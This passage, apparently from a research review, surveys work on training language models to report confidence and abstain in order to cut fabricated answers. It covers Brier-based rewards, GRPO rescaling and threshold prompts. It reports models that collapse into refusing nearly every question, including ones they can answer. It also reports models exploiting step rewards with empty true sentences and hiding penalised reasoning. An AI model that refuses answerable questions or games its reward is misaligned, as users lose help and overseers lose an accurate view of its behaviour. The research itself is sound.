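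This has a simple interpretation. An answer with confidence c stays visible at a fraction c of the thresholds. The average share of right answers shown is therefore the model's accuracy times its mean confidence when right, and the same holds for wrong answers. Accuracy cancels out, which leaves

gain = ln(mean confidence when right / mean confidence when wrong).

A gain of 0.802 means mean confidence was about 2.2 times as high for right answers as for wrong ones. Because only the ratio matters, a model with mean confidence of 15% on right answers and 5% on wrong ones would score higher than one with 90% and 45%.

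The last column of the table gives the share of questions on which the system withheld a wrong answer, minus the share on which it withheld a right one. Both shares are calculated at a fixed threshold of 50%.

| | Correct if always answering | Signal-to-noise gain | Wrong withheld minus right withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BeyondAIME:** before training | 29.1% | 0.084 | 4.7 points |
| Binary reward, stated confidence | 36.1% | 0.101 | 2.7 points |
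| Brier-based reward | 39.5% | 0.802 | 38.7 points |
| Critic's estimate | 38.7% | 1.202 | 41.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.207 | 3.8 points |
| **SimpleQA:** before training | 6.2% | 0.066 | 8.0 points |
| Brier-based reward | 5.8% | 0.411 | 48.2 points |
| Critic's estimate | 3.1% | 0.211 | 20.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.498 | 29.1 points |

With the Brier-based reward and a threshold of 50%, the system showed a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 78.2% of the BeyondAIME problems. On the rest, it showed a wrong answer or withheld a right one. It therefore showed wrong answers on at most 21.8% of the problems, compared with 60.5% if it had shown every answer. At least 64% of the answers it did show were right.

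The same calculation for SimpleQA gives a narrow range, because the model had few right answers to withhold. It would show a wrong answer to between 40% and 46% of the questions, down from 94% without withholding. Before training, the same threshold would have left wrong answers to at least 80%. So training on mathematics roughly halved the number of factual fabrications that would get past the filter. But at most 11% of the answers that got past it were right, although the model had given each one a confidence of at least 50%. Much of the calibration evidently did not transfer from mathematics to factual questions, although Wu and colleagues describe it as a skill that transfers between subjects.

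Wu and colleagues compared their small model with GPT-5 in January 2026, and later models may do better. They prompted GPT-5 to state its confidence but did not train it. On BeyondAIME, the small model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than GPT-5's did. But GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems and the small model solved 39.5%, a share that no confidence threshold can raise. GPT-5 also had the higher gain on SimpleQA.

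The critic's success on BeyondAIME is further evidence that labelling and answering are separate. The model that wrote the answers was trained on an ordinary binary reward, yet the critic's estimates identified its errors about as well as the stated confidence of a model trained to report confidence. On SimpleQA, the critic ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.70 for the Brier-based reward. But its estimates were far too high, so a 50% threshold withheld few answers.

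The critic was less useful in the middle of a solution. Wu and colleagues found that its estimate fell when the solution reached a contradiction, rather than at the earlier step where the mistake occurred. The critic predicts whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current statement is true.

The researchers also trained the model to label each claim in its written solutions, and had GPT-5 judge which claims were correct. With the better of their two methods, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.79, while the share of correct claims went from 55.8% to 53.7%. The model became better at marking its false claims but still made about as many of them.

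Confidence labels can also improve answers even when no answers are withheld. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and weighted each response's vote by its stated confidence, which produced more right answers than an ordinary majority vote. But good calibration alone doesn't guarantee such a gain. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can give one right and one wrong answer to the same question, state 50% confidence in both, and be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence doesn't help choose between them.

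### Is a doubtful invention still a fabrication?

If a fabrication is a false statement presented as fact, the answer depends on whether the user sees the model's confidence. "Dr. David W. Schiedek, 25% confident" is a poor guess, but the reader can see that it is doubtful. If an application displays only the name, or a later program copies only the name into a document, the reader can't tell it from any other fabrication. He et al. avoid this question by counting every incorrect answer as a hallucination. By that standard, RLCR removed almost no hallucinations on HotpotQA or SimpleQA.

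Tan and colleagues leave open what a model without enough information should do. It could state with full confidence that the information is insufficient, or it could speculate with near-zero confidence and point out what is missing. A speculative answer may help a researcher who can check it, but will mislead someone who can't or doesn't.

Some newer methods train the model itself to withhold answers. A method from He and colleagues trains it to meet an explicit confidence target, so no separate program has to decide which answers to show. *CalibraRL* (2026), designed for models that answer from retrieved documents, combines abstention with a Brier-style penalty. A wrong answer loses at least a full point however low the model's confidence, and more if the confidence is high. The model therefore can't escape the penalty for a wrong guess by reporting low confidence, as it can under RLCR,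 where a wrong answer at zero confidence loses nothing. *CalibraRL* uses the model's confidence only to set the size of the reward, and does not train the confidence score directly.

### Does stated confidence track truth or commitment?

Withholding answers with low stated confidence works only if that confidence helps predict whether an answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer, which may be wrong.

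Kumaran tested eight released models in two stages. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing what would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, showing it to a fictitious user, or to replace it with "I don't know". If confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict this choice only about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right. It predicted the choice better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The gap was about the same for reasoning models as for the others.

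The gap alone doesn't prove the point. If a model abstains whenever an imperfect estimate of correctness is below some level, the estimate will predict abstention very well and correctness less well, even though it contains only evidence about correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran used the probabilities that four non-reasoning models gave to the answer options, which tracked correctness better than stated confidence did. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that these probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, which is about chance.

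Measurements inside Gemma 4, an open model from Google, were consistent with this. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, using the network's activity just after an answer and before any mention of abstaining. A similar classifier that predicted whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. The model abstained more often when Kumaran shifted its activity in the direction associated with low stated confidence, leaving out the part shared with the answer probabilities.

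The case is weaker for the reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer poorly measures the evidence after a long reasoning trace. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than that probability did in four of the seven comparisons. Kumaran also accepts that stated confidence identifies right answers better than chance. All the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

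The objection applies most directly to models that have not been trained to match their confidence to their accuracy. Kumaran did not retrain any of the eight models, and suggests that current training may reward a cautious or confident manner regardless of whether the answer is correct. A Brier or log reward explicitly scores confidence against correctness. If such training only lowered all the confidence scores without reordering them, AUROC would not change, because it depends only on their order. In *Rewarding Doubt*, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. In the mathematics experiments of Wu and colleagues, it was 0.90 on BeyondAIME with the Brier-based reward and 0.79 with the binary reward.

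These results are for the kind of question the models had trained on. On SimpleQA, RLCR's AUROC was 0.60. Kumaran, who used different questions, found a range of 0.53 to 0.65 for untrained non-reasoning models rating their confidence in words. If confidence on questions like SimpleQA's still reflects how committed the model is to an answer more than whether the answer is true, filtering by confidence will mostly catch fabrications the model would have been willing to drop anyway and miss the ones it would stick to.

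## Why do some models trained to abstain refuse almost everything?

Training a model to abstain can make it refuse every question. When Jha and colleagues raised the answer threshold to 65%, Granite abstained on every medical question. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a puzzle model with an error penalty of 20, and it also stopped answering altogether.

Refusing every question is sometimes the best policy, and may have been for Granite if it couldn't distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. But Che and colleagues showed that a model can stop answering even questions it nearly always gets right. They attribute this to how training adjusts the model rather than to uncertainty about those answers.

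### How caution spreads to easy questions

Che and colleagues trained models on a mixture of hard and easy trivia questions. The model answered the hard questions, which made up 80% of the mixture, correctly 15–35% of the time, and the easy ones at least 90% of the time. A wrong answer lost 4.5 points, so the answer threshold was 82%. The table gives the expected points for three policies on 100 such questions, assuming that the model gets 25% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones right.

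| Policy | 80 hard questions | 20 easy questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −250 | +14.5 | −235.5 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0 | +14.5 | +14.5 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy answers only the easy questions, but a model that starts by answering everything can gain 235.5 of the 250 available points by abstaining on every question.

If a model had separate parameters for each question, training would lower the probability of answering on hard questions and leave it high on easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that such a model ends up close to the best policy. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes it less likely to answer one question can have the same effect on others. In this example, the hard questions push the probability of answering down about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones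 push it up.

Once a model rarely answers, training on easy questions can't correct its excessive refusals. The model learns only from the responses it samples, so if it answers an easy question once in 10,000 attempts, it almost never receives the reward for answering. If p is the probability of answering, the strength of the training signal toward answering is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.0001 when p is 0.01%.

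The average reward rises from about −2.4 points per question towards 0 as the model stops answering, so a developer who watched only this number would see steady improvement.

### Why doesn't the original model pull it back?

Developers often add a KL anchor, a penalty for behaving differently from the original model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. One would expect the anchor to stop a model that used to answer nearly everything from refusing everything.

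To see why it fails, let v be the log-odds of answering, ln(p/(1 − p)), and v₀ the log-odds in the original model. Let β be the strength of the anchor and m the expected score for answering. For a single question, training pushes v in proportion to

p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The β term pulls the model back toward v₀, and it grows as v moves further away. But the factor p(1 − p) multiplies this term as well as the reward, and as p approaches zero, that factor shrinks much faster than the distance grows. Suppose the original model answers 88% of the time and β is 0.01. At p = 50%, the pull is about 0.005. At p = 0.002%, v is more than six times as far from v₀, but the pull is about 2,000 times weaker.

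The anchor also penalizes total abstention only slightly. As is usual, it compares the two models on the trained model's responses. The original model abstained 12% of the time, so the divergence for a model that always abstains is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which subtracts 0.02 points per question at this β. Always abstaining avoids losing about 2.4. Comparing the models on the original's responses would prevent total abstention, because the divergence would grow without limit as the trained model's probability of answering approached zero.

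A collapsed model can recover in principle. Its remaining answers come increasingly from questions where answering earns more reward than abstaining, which can eventually reverse the push toward abstention. But recovery can take an extremely long time if the model's decision depends on a confidence signal with a limited range. In simulations of such a model with a strong signal, Che and colleagues found that the best policy would answer 47% of questions. After 10,000 steps, the simulated model was still more likely to abstain than answer on every question.

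### Did real models stop answering questions they could answer?

The theorems cover a simplified decision rule, so Che and colleagues also trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on the mixture described above. They limited the first token of each response to two options, answer or refuse, so that they could read the exact probability of answering. The training algorithm compared each response's reward with the average of the others in its group and did not divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty of 4.5 points had its full effect.

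The researchers then measured the effect on 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When they forced the model to answer, it still got 94–97% of these questions right, so it had not lost the knowledge.

In the original run, the rewards on the hard questions stopped the model from answering the easy ones. The researchers found this with a control run that used the same questions and the same random choices. They removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL anchor on them, and the median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000.

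At the end of training, the researchers measured the total strength of the reward's push on a fixed set of questions. It was exactly 0 in the collapsed model and 108 in the control. The anchor's pull on the decision to answer had also fallen almost to zero, to less than 0.0000000002.

The larger Qwen2.5-7B also came to refuse almost everything, although it was more cautious to begin with. When it had the option to abstain, it answered 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without that option. Its median probability of answering fell sharply by the tenth step and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean was only 0.65 at the end, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0. There was only one run of each kind at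 this size, so the evidence for the timing of the recovery is weak.

Mohamadi and colleagues saw a similar collapse and recovery in their logic puzzles. With an error penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. They interpret this as the model learning which puzzles are worth attempting. The pattern also fits Che and colleagues' account, but no control run shows whether the hard puzzles caused the model to temporarily refuse the easy ones.

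### How can GRPO erase the designed penalty?

Standard GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model rarely answers, and a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven abstentions. If the answer is wrong and loses λ points, the group's mean is −λ/8 and its standard deviation is λ√7/8. The wrong answer's advantage is then −√7, or about −2.65, whatever the value of λ. By the same calculation, a single right answer gets about +2.65.

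The designed penalty has disappeared. A right answer now gains exactly as much as a wrong one loses, as if λ were 1. If q is the chance that the answer is right, the average advantage of answering is

2.65q − 2.65(1 − q) = 2.65(2q − 1),

which is positive when q is above 50%. The answer threshold has moved to one half.

With a designed penalty of 4.5 points for wrong answers, a model that has a 70% chance of being right should abstain, because answering loses 0.65 points on average. But in groups where the model answers only once, the average advantage of answering is +1.06, so GRPO trains it to answer. The same happens on every question where its chance of being right is between 50% and 82%.

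When a group contains several answers, the designed threshold applies again and the model becomes less likely to answer these questions. The two effects balance when the model gives roughly one answer per group. For questions in this range, group size therefore determines how often the model answers, and a larger penalty does not stop it from answering.

If all eight responses are abstentions, every advantage is zero. When the model answers only 0.1% of the time, this happens in about 99% of groups. Some developers discard groups in which every response gets the same reward, and sample new ones until they have enough useful groups. Che and colleagues show that this does not prevent the collapse. Each training step has a larger effect but needs proportionally more responses, so the reward's expected effect per generated response is unchanged.

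They confirmed the change in penalty by exact calculation and by training a four-parameter decision rule on answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B had already generated. When answers were rare, the push was equally strong at every penalty they compared. They did not test this result by training a full language model with GRPO.

### Does training confidence avoid the collapse?

As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and training an estimate of its chance of being right. The reward gives 2 points for a correct answer and adds a Brier term for the estimate. The system abstains only after training, by withholding any answer whose estimate is below the threshold. Because the model always answers during training, the reward always depends on whether its answers are right.

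They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on the same mixture. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The share of easy questions the system would show an answer to rose from 47% to about 80%, whereas the penalised model had stopped answering them. In the single run with the 7B model, this share reached 98%, with an accuracy of 94% and a Brier score of 0.05.

In these experiments, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they don't show that a written confidence score would work equally well. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that a written score can avoid the collapse into refusing almost everything, since their RLCR models kept answering.

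A proper scoring rule is not enough if it scores some confidence levels the same. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave all confidence levels below the answer threshold the same score. Honest reporting still earned the maximum score, but once the model's confidence was below the threshold, small changes to it had no effect on the score. The learned confidence got stuck there, and the system made worse decisions about when to answer.

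Training abstention directly can still work better when the model does not collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalised models with an RLCR-style model on competition mathematics, withholding the RLCR-style model's answers when its confidence was below the relevant threshold. The two approaches scored equally well when errors carried no penalty, and the penalised models scored higher at every other penalty. Their advantage was largest at high penalties, even though that is where one might most expect a collapse.

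Another approach keeps abstention in training but adjusts its reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the reward for abstaining starts at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right. It moves towards −1 if the model abstains too often in the current batch and towards +1 if it abstains too rarely. The adjustment must take effect before the model collapses into always abstaining, because GRPO provides no training signal from a group in which every response abstains, whatever reward they all receive.

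### Can a model follow a threshold stated in the prompt?

Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to follow Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, which states the penalty in each question. For each training example, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt in the rubric's wording, and applied the matching penalty to wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

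The model did not learn to use the stated threshold, t. Its rates of abstention and wrong answers were about the same at every value. Even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining never earns more reward than answering, it abstained so often that it was often less accurate than a model trained with a binary reward. At t = 1, where it should have abstained unless it was certain, it still gave wrong answers.

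One would expect this from a model that had learned a single level of caution, because any compromise between the thresholds is too cautious for the lowest and not cautious enough for the highest. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the random thresholds, which made the training signal noisy.

GRPO may have contributed, because its rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups, which are probably common on difficult mathematics problems, do not train the model to take the threshold into account.

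But rescaling cannot be the whole explanation, since Mohamadi and colleagues used an algorithm that does not rescale and still saw only a weak response to stated penalties. They drew penalties from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which average 3.6. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than one trained on the varying penalties. They suggest that the variation acted partly as noise during training, so the model learned to respond to the average.

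Models can partly follow a stated threshold, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B did so without any retraining. The model gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-percentage-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. The training data were trivia questions with target responses that depended on the threshold stated in the prompt, either 50% or 90%. In tests, the model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%.

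Even this caution depended on the wording of the prompt. When Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", which contained no information about the stakes, the model answered 93–94% of questions at the 75% threshold.

Training with four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and it almost never answered a question at a high threshold that it had declined at a lower one. This was only one run, and it also used more training examples. The brevity instruction still made this model answer 93% of questions. So the failure in Wu and colleagues' experiments does not show that models can't learn to follow a stated threshold, but the ability has been fragile where it has appeared.

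### Why didn't TruthRL collapse?

TruthRL's main models abstained more after training but still answered many questions. Che and colleagues offer two reasons why this does not contradict their analysis. First, TruthRL uses an error penalty of 1, so GRPO's effective penalty equals the designed one. Second, a collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, which may not have been true of TruthRL's training questions, particularly when the model had retrieved documents.

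The point about the penalty explains why the answer threshold did not move, but not why the models kept answering, since answering everything also loses points at λ = 1 if fewer than half the answers are right. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a 2025 knowledge test that scores answers this way. Only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero on it.

The point about question difficulty fits the runs with retrieval. The copies of Llama and Qwen trained with the binary reward got about half of their answers right on the four test sets, so answering everything roughly broke even. Without retrieval, Llama got 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong, and Qwen got 28.6% right and 70.6% wrong. Under TruthRL's reward, those results would lose Llama about 27 points per 100 questions and Qwen about 42. If the training questions were about as hard, the condition for a collapse was met, yet the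 copies trained with the ternary reward answered 52% and 32% of the test questions.

Other differences may also have kept TruthRL's models from refusing almost everything. With a penalty of 1, answering a question with a 25% chance of success loses 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.1 points at a penalty of 4.5, so training on hard questions pushes a model less strongly towards abstaining. TruthRL's models also wrote their refusals freely, often after some reasoning, whereas Che and colleagues made their models choose between answering and refusing at the first token. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested free-form refusals, and their evidence comes from one family of models on short trivia questions, with a training mixture designed to meet the condition for collapse.

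TruthRL's one near-total collapse, under the string-matching grader, fits the theory better. If that grader rejected many correct answers, answering everything lost more points.

### What does a collapse show about guessing?

Kalai and colleagues reason from what a test-taker should do to earn the most points. The collapsed models responded to the reward within ten steps, but they didn't maximize their points. They abstained even when they had a 95% chance of answering correctly, although answering would earn 0.7 points on average with a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer.

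A collapse therefore does not refute the guessing explanation, because the control run shows that the reward changed the models' willingness to answer, which is the kind of influence the explanation requires. But a collapse does not confirm the explanation either, because refusing to answer prevents wrong answers, whatever their cause.

Successful training results also need careful interpretation. With GRPO and λ = 1, the intended threshold is 50%, and so is the threshold that GRPO substitutes when answers are rare. A model that abstains sensibly in such an experiment may therefore not be responding to the size of the penalty at all. The experiments in which Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty without rescaling are more informative, because the answers their models stopped giving at higher penalties mostly had about the success rate that the rule predicts.

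The mechanism should also work in reverse under binary grading. When the model has no chance of answering a question correctly, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so training on that question does not favor answering. But training rewards answers to questions the model can get right, and because the parameters are shared, this can make it answer the impossible questions too. As abstentions become rare, the factor p(1 − p) approaches zero again, and training does little to restore them. Che and colleagues did not test this direction, but it would help to explain why binary training removed nearly all of Llama's abstentions, including on questions where guesses are rarely correct. Some fabrications would then come from a general tendency to answer that the grading had reinforced, even where a guess had almost no expected reward.

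## Does rewarding truthful reasoning steps do more than regrading the answer?

If the trace-habit explanation is right, rewarding true statements in the trace should cut fabrication more than changing the reward for the answer. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each change alone and both together on the same model. Regrading the answer removed more than twice as many wrong answers as checking the steps did. Other experiments show that step rewards can make traces more truthful, but their effect on answers varies, and some of that effect may come from extra abstention.

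### How does a step reward work?

Li and Ng blame fabrication on all-or-nothing grades for final answers. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), also grades the reasoning trace. A program splits the trace into sentences, and a second model compares each one with Wikipedia passages about the question. A sentence scores +1 if the passages imply it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The response earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus the average of its sentence scores. FSPO also reverses a sentence's advantage when GRPO would reinforce a contradicted sentence or discourage a supported one.

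Scoring the sentences gives the model a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong, because the sentence scores still differ. It also discourages guessing. If a model gives a wrong date and supports it with one claim that the passages contradict, it scores −1, while "I don't know" after a neutral remark scores 0. The wrong guess therefore scores one point less than abstaining, as it would under a ternary reward with λ = 1. But if the model supports the date with an invented obituary that the passages don't mention, the claim counts as neutral and isn't penalized.

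Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions with step rewards and 8,000 mathematics problems with ordinary grading. The table shows the percentage of correct or truthful answers for two of the models.

| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B:** before training | 38.2% | 48.0% | 39.5% | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| FSPO | 58.4% | 83.0% | 52.0% | 89.5% | 75.5% |
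| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:** before training | 26.4% | 36.7% | 12.2% | 77.5% | 33.1% |
| FSPO | 41.1% | 67.1% | 42.0% | 86.2% | 68.3% |

The first three tests measure fabrication, and the last two measure mathematical ability. Much of the improvement could come from reinforcement learning in general, so a fairer comparison is with a copy of Qwen that Li and Ng trained on the same questions with plain GRPO. FSPO scored higher than this copy on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, and its reasoning traces had higher factuality scores at about the same length.

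All three fabrication tests grade answers, not traces. In TruthfulQA and HalluQA, another language model judges whether an answer is truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model picks the factually correct one of two candidate answers, so random guessing would score 50%. Li and Ng also used these tests to show that reasoning models fabricate more than ordinary ones. On HaluEval-QA, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8%, but four models fine-tuned on R1's output scored 12% to 34%. Those four scores are below chance, so part of the gap probably has another cause, such as responses that don't contain a usable choice. The same problem may have lowered Llama's score before training and exaggerated its improvement.

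Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, also blame outcome-only rewards, but they reward reasoning steps for depth rather than truth. They measure depth by how much the model's prediction of the next word changes across its later layers. Their method improved accuracy over standard GRPO, but they did not test whether rewarding true statements reduces false ones.

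### Can traces get worse while answers get better?

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tracked the traces and answers of small reasoning models separately during training. The models answered questions about a supplied text, and a larger model judged whether the text supported each statement. Before training, the text supported 67% of the answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave to questions about news articles, but only 6% of its traces had no unsupported sentences.

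During training with plain GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers, this model's traces became less faithful to the text while its answers became more faithful. This is good evidence that outcome-only training can make traces worse. It is also evidence against the last link in the trace-habit explanation, because the falsehoods in the traces did not spread to the answers.

The results for answers differed in other models. The table shows the share of answers that the text supported, averaged over five question sets.

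| | DeepSeek 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.2% | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Plain GRPO | 77.3% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Nie and colleagues' step rewards | 79.8% | 83.5% | 91.5% |

The results for Qwen3-1.7B fit the trace-habit explanation better. Plain GRPO lowered the faithfulness of its answers by 8 points, and both methods that reward steps prevented this drop. The guessing explanation can also account for the drop, since binary grading rewards a right answer even when the model guessed or recalled it instead of finding it in the text.

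Nie and colleagues reward reasoning steps in two ways. When the answer is right, each sentence of the trace gains or loses credit depending on whether the text supports it. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the algorithm also cuts the trace off just before it, has the model continue from there, and compares the two versions to find which continuation leads to a better result. Without this resampling, the text supported only 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers, about the same as before training and 10 points below plain GRPO. Scoring individual sentences alone therefore did not make this model's answers more faithful, although it made them more accurate than plain GRPO did.

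To test whether false statements in a trace matter when the answer is right, the researchers collected correct answers whose traces contained false statements and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about those statements. The DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59% of the questions. This figure is inflated, because each case had five candidate questions and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors. But it suggests that many of the false statements were real misreadings that the model would repeat if a user asked about them. On a set of such questions, the share of supported answers rose from 41% before training to 53% with plain GRPO and 66% with step rewards.

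Models can also exploit a step reward by writing sentences that are true but add nothing, so Nie and colleagues penalise sentences that repeat earlier ones. Penalising written reasoning can hide a behaviour instead of removing it, because a model can avoid the penalty by no longer writing about the behaviour.

### Which change removes more wrong answers?

Gui and colleagues used questions that require combining facts from several documents. They made some unanswerable by removing a document the model needed, and counted "I don't know" as the correct answer to those. Even their plain GRPO baseline therefore rewards abstention on unanswerable questions, though on answerable ones it gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer.

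The answer reward depends on how well the model did before training. If it got a share x of the questions right and a share y wrong, a correct answer earns y points, a wrong one loses x and an unnecessary abstention gets 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong on the training questions, so a wrong answer loses 3.6 times as much as a correct one earns, and the answer threshold is about 78%. GRPO's rescaling can move the effective threshold, as it does with other error penalties.

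The step check compares each step with the documents needed for the answer. Unsupported steps get no credit when the response's reward is above average, and supported steps get no penalty when it is below average. The check is stricter than a test of truth because it also rejects true statements that are irrelevant to the question.

The table gives Qwen's averages over three question sets. The last column, calculated as the remainder, is the share of questions on which the model abstained although it could have answered from the documents.

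| | Correct | Wrong | Unnecessary abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| Plain GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Answer reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% | 11.4% |
| Step check only | 77.8% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% | 10.3% |
| Ternary reward | 82.2% | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| FSPO | 66.0% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| *KnowRL* | 75.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

Compared with plain GRPO, the answer reward reduced wrong answers by 5.6 points and the step check reduced them by 2.4. This is the opposite of what the trace-habit explanation predicts. The step check also increased unnecessary abstentions by 7.4 points, so extra abstention could account for the whole drop in wrong answers. Unnecessary abstentions may have increased because the check removes the penalty on supported steps even when they lead to an unnecessary "I don't know".

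Adding the step check to the answer reward was more useful. It reduced wrong answers by a further 1.5 points, raised correct answers by 2.6, and slightly reduced unnecessary abstentions. Some errors evidently come from faulty steps that better grading of the answer doesn't fix.

A ternary reward changes the advantage of every sentence in a response, so in earlier experiments it might have reduced fabrication by making the reasoning traces more truthful. Gui and colleagues provide evidence on this by measuring the share of supported steps as Qwen trained. With both of their changes, the share rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Neither plain GRPO nor the ternary reward of Wei and colleagues improved the share meaningfully, yet the ternary reward reduced wrong answers from 14.4% to 9.3%. At least in this experiment, fabrication in answers fell by about a third without a comparable improvement in the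 traces. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had counted false steps separately from irrelevant ones.

The last two rows of the table show FSPO and KnowRL, earlier methods that reward factual traces. *KnowRL* (2025) adds a factual accuracy check to the reward for reasoning, partly because models that do not know the limits of their knowledge guess to get the reward. On Qwen, both methods produced more wrong answers than plain GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FSPO reduced wrong answers from 16.1% to 11.8%, but unnecessary abstentions rose from 3.2% to 15.2%. KnowRL increased wrong answers slightly, to 17.7%. Gui and colleagues ran both methods as competitors to their own, and both might do better with other settings or on the tasks their designers chose.

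### What happened when TruthRL rewarded good reasoning?

Wei and colleagues also tried adding a reward for reasoning quality to their ternary reward. They did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, with retrieved documents, and combined the two rewards in three ways:

- Multiplicative: the answer's reward times 1 plus the reasoning score.
- Additive: the answer's reward plus a fraction of the reasoning score.
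- Conditional: the reasoning score replaces the reward for a correct answer, and other rewards stay the same.

| | Correct | Wrong | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward only | 56.6% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| Multiplicative | 56.4% | 19.4% | 54.7% |
| Additive | 55.2% | 19.1% | 59.1% |
| Conditional | 54.9% | 19.3% | 55.1% |

The share of wrong answers hardly changed, but this does not count against the trace-habit explanation. Two of the three versions lowered the reasoning score and the third raised it by only 2.5 points, so the experiment cannot show how better reasoning would affect the answers.

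The formulas help explain the small effect. If the reasoning score runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer under the multiplicative version loses 2 points when its reasoning is perfect but only 1 when its reasoning is worthless. The conditional version ignores the reasoning behind wrong answers. Only the additive version rewards good reasoning whatever the answer, but it may also discourage abstention. Before training, abstentions had an average reasoning score of 0%, compared with 12% for wrong answers and 92% for correct ones.

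The reward also scored the overall quality of the reasoning instead of checking each statement for truth, and a well-organised trace can still contain an invented source. All the versions started from a ternary reward that had already removed many wrong answers, so the experiment does not show what a reasoning reward would do under binary grading. The model was also small, and results might differ with a larger one. The result is therefore weak evidence against trace habits, though it shows that a general score for good reasoning is not an easy way to reduce fabrication.

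### Do faulty reasoning and missing knowledge need different rewards?

A model may get a question wrong because it made a reasoning mistake or because it never learned the necessary fact. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward the model differently in these two cases. To deal with missing knowledge, the algorithm samples 16 responses to each question and, much as KARL does, rewards abstention only if none is right.

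To deal with faulty reasoning, the model writes a short reflection between its trace and its final answer on whether its draft answer is reliable. It gains a point if this judgement is correct and loses one otherwise. This method is closer to training for calibrated confidence than to FSPO, because the reward does not check individual steps.

Huang and colleagues tested the two rewards separately and together on Qwen2.5-7B, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The share of wrong answers is calculated from their coverage and accuracy figures.

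| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or invalid | Wrong drafts judged reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 84.6% | 15.2% | 0.2% | 28% |
| Reflection reward | 85.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 19% |
| Abstention reward | 84.3% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 20% |
| Both | 85.0% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 11% |

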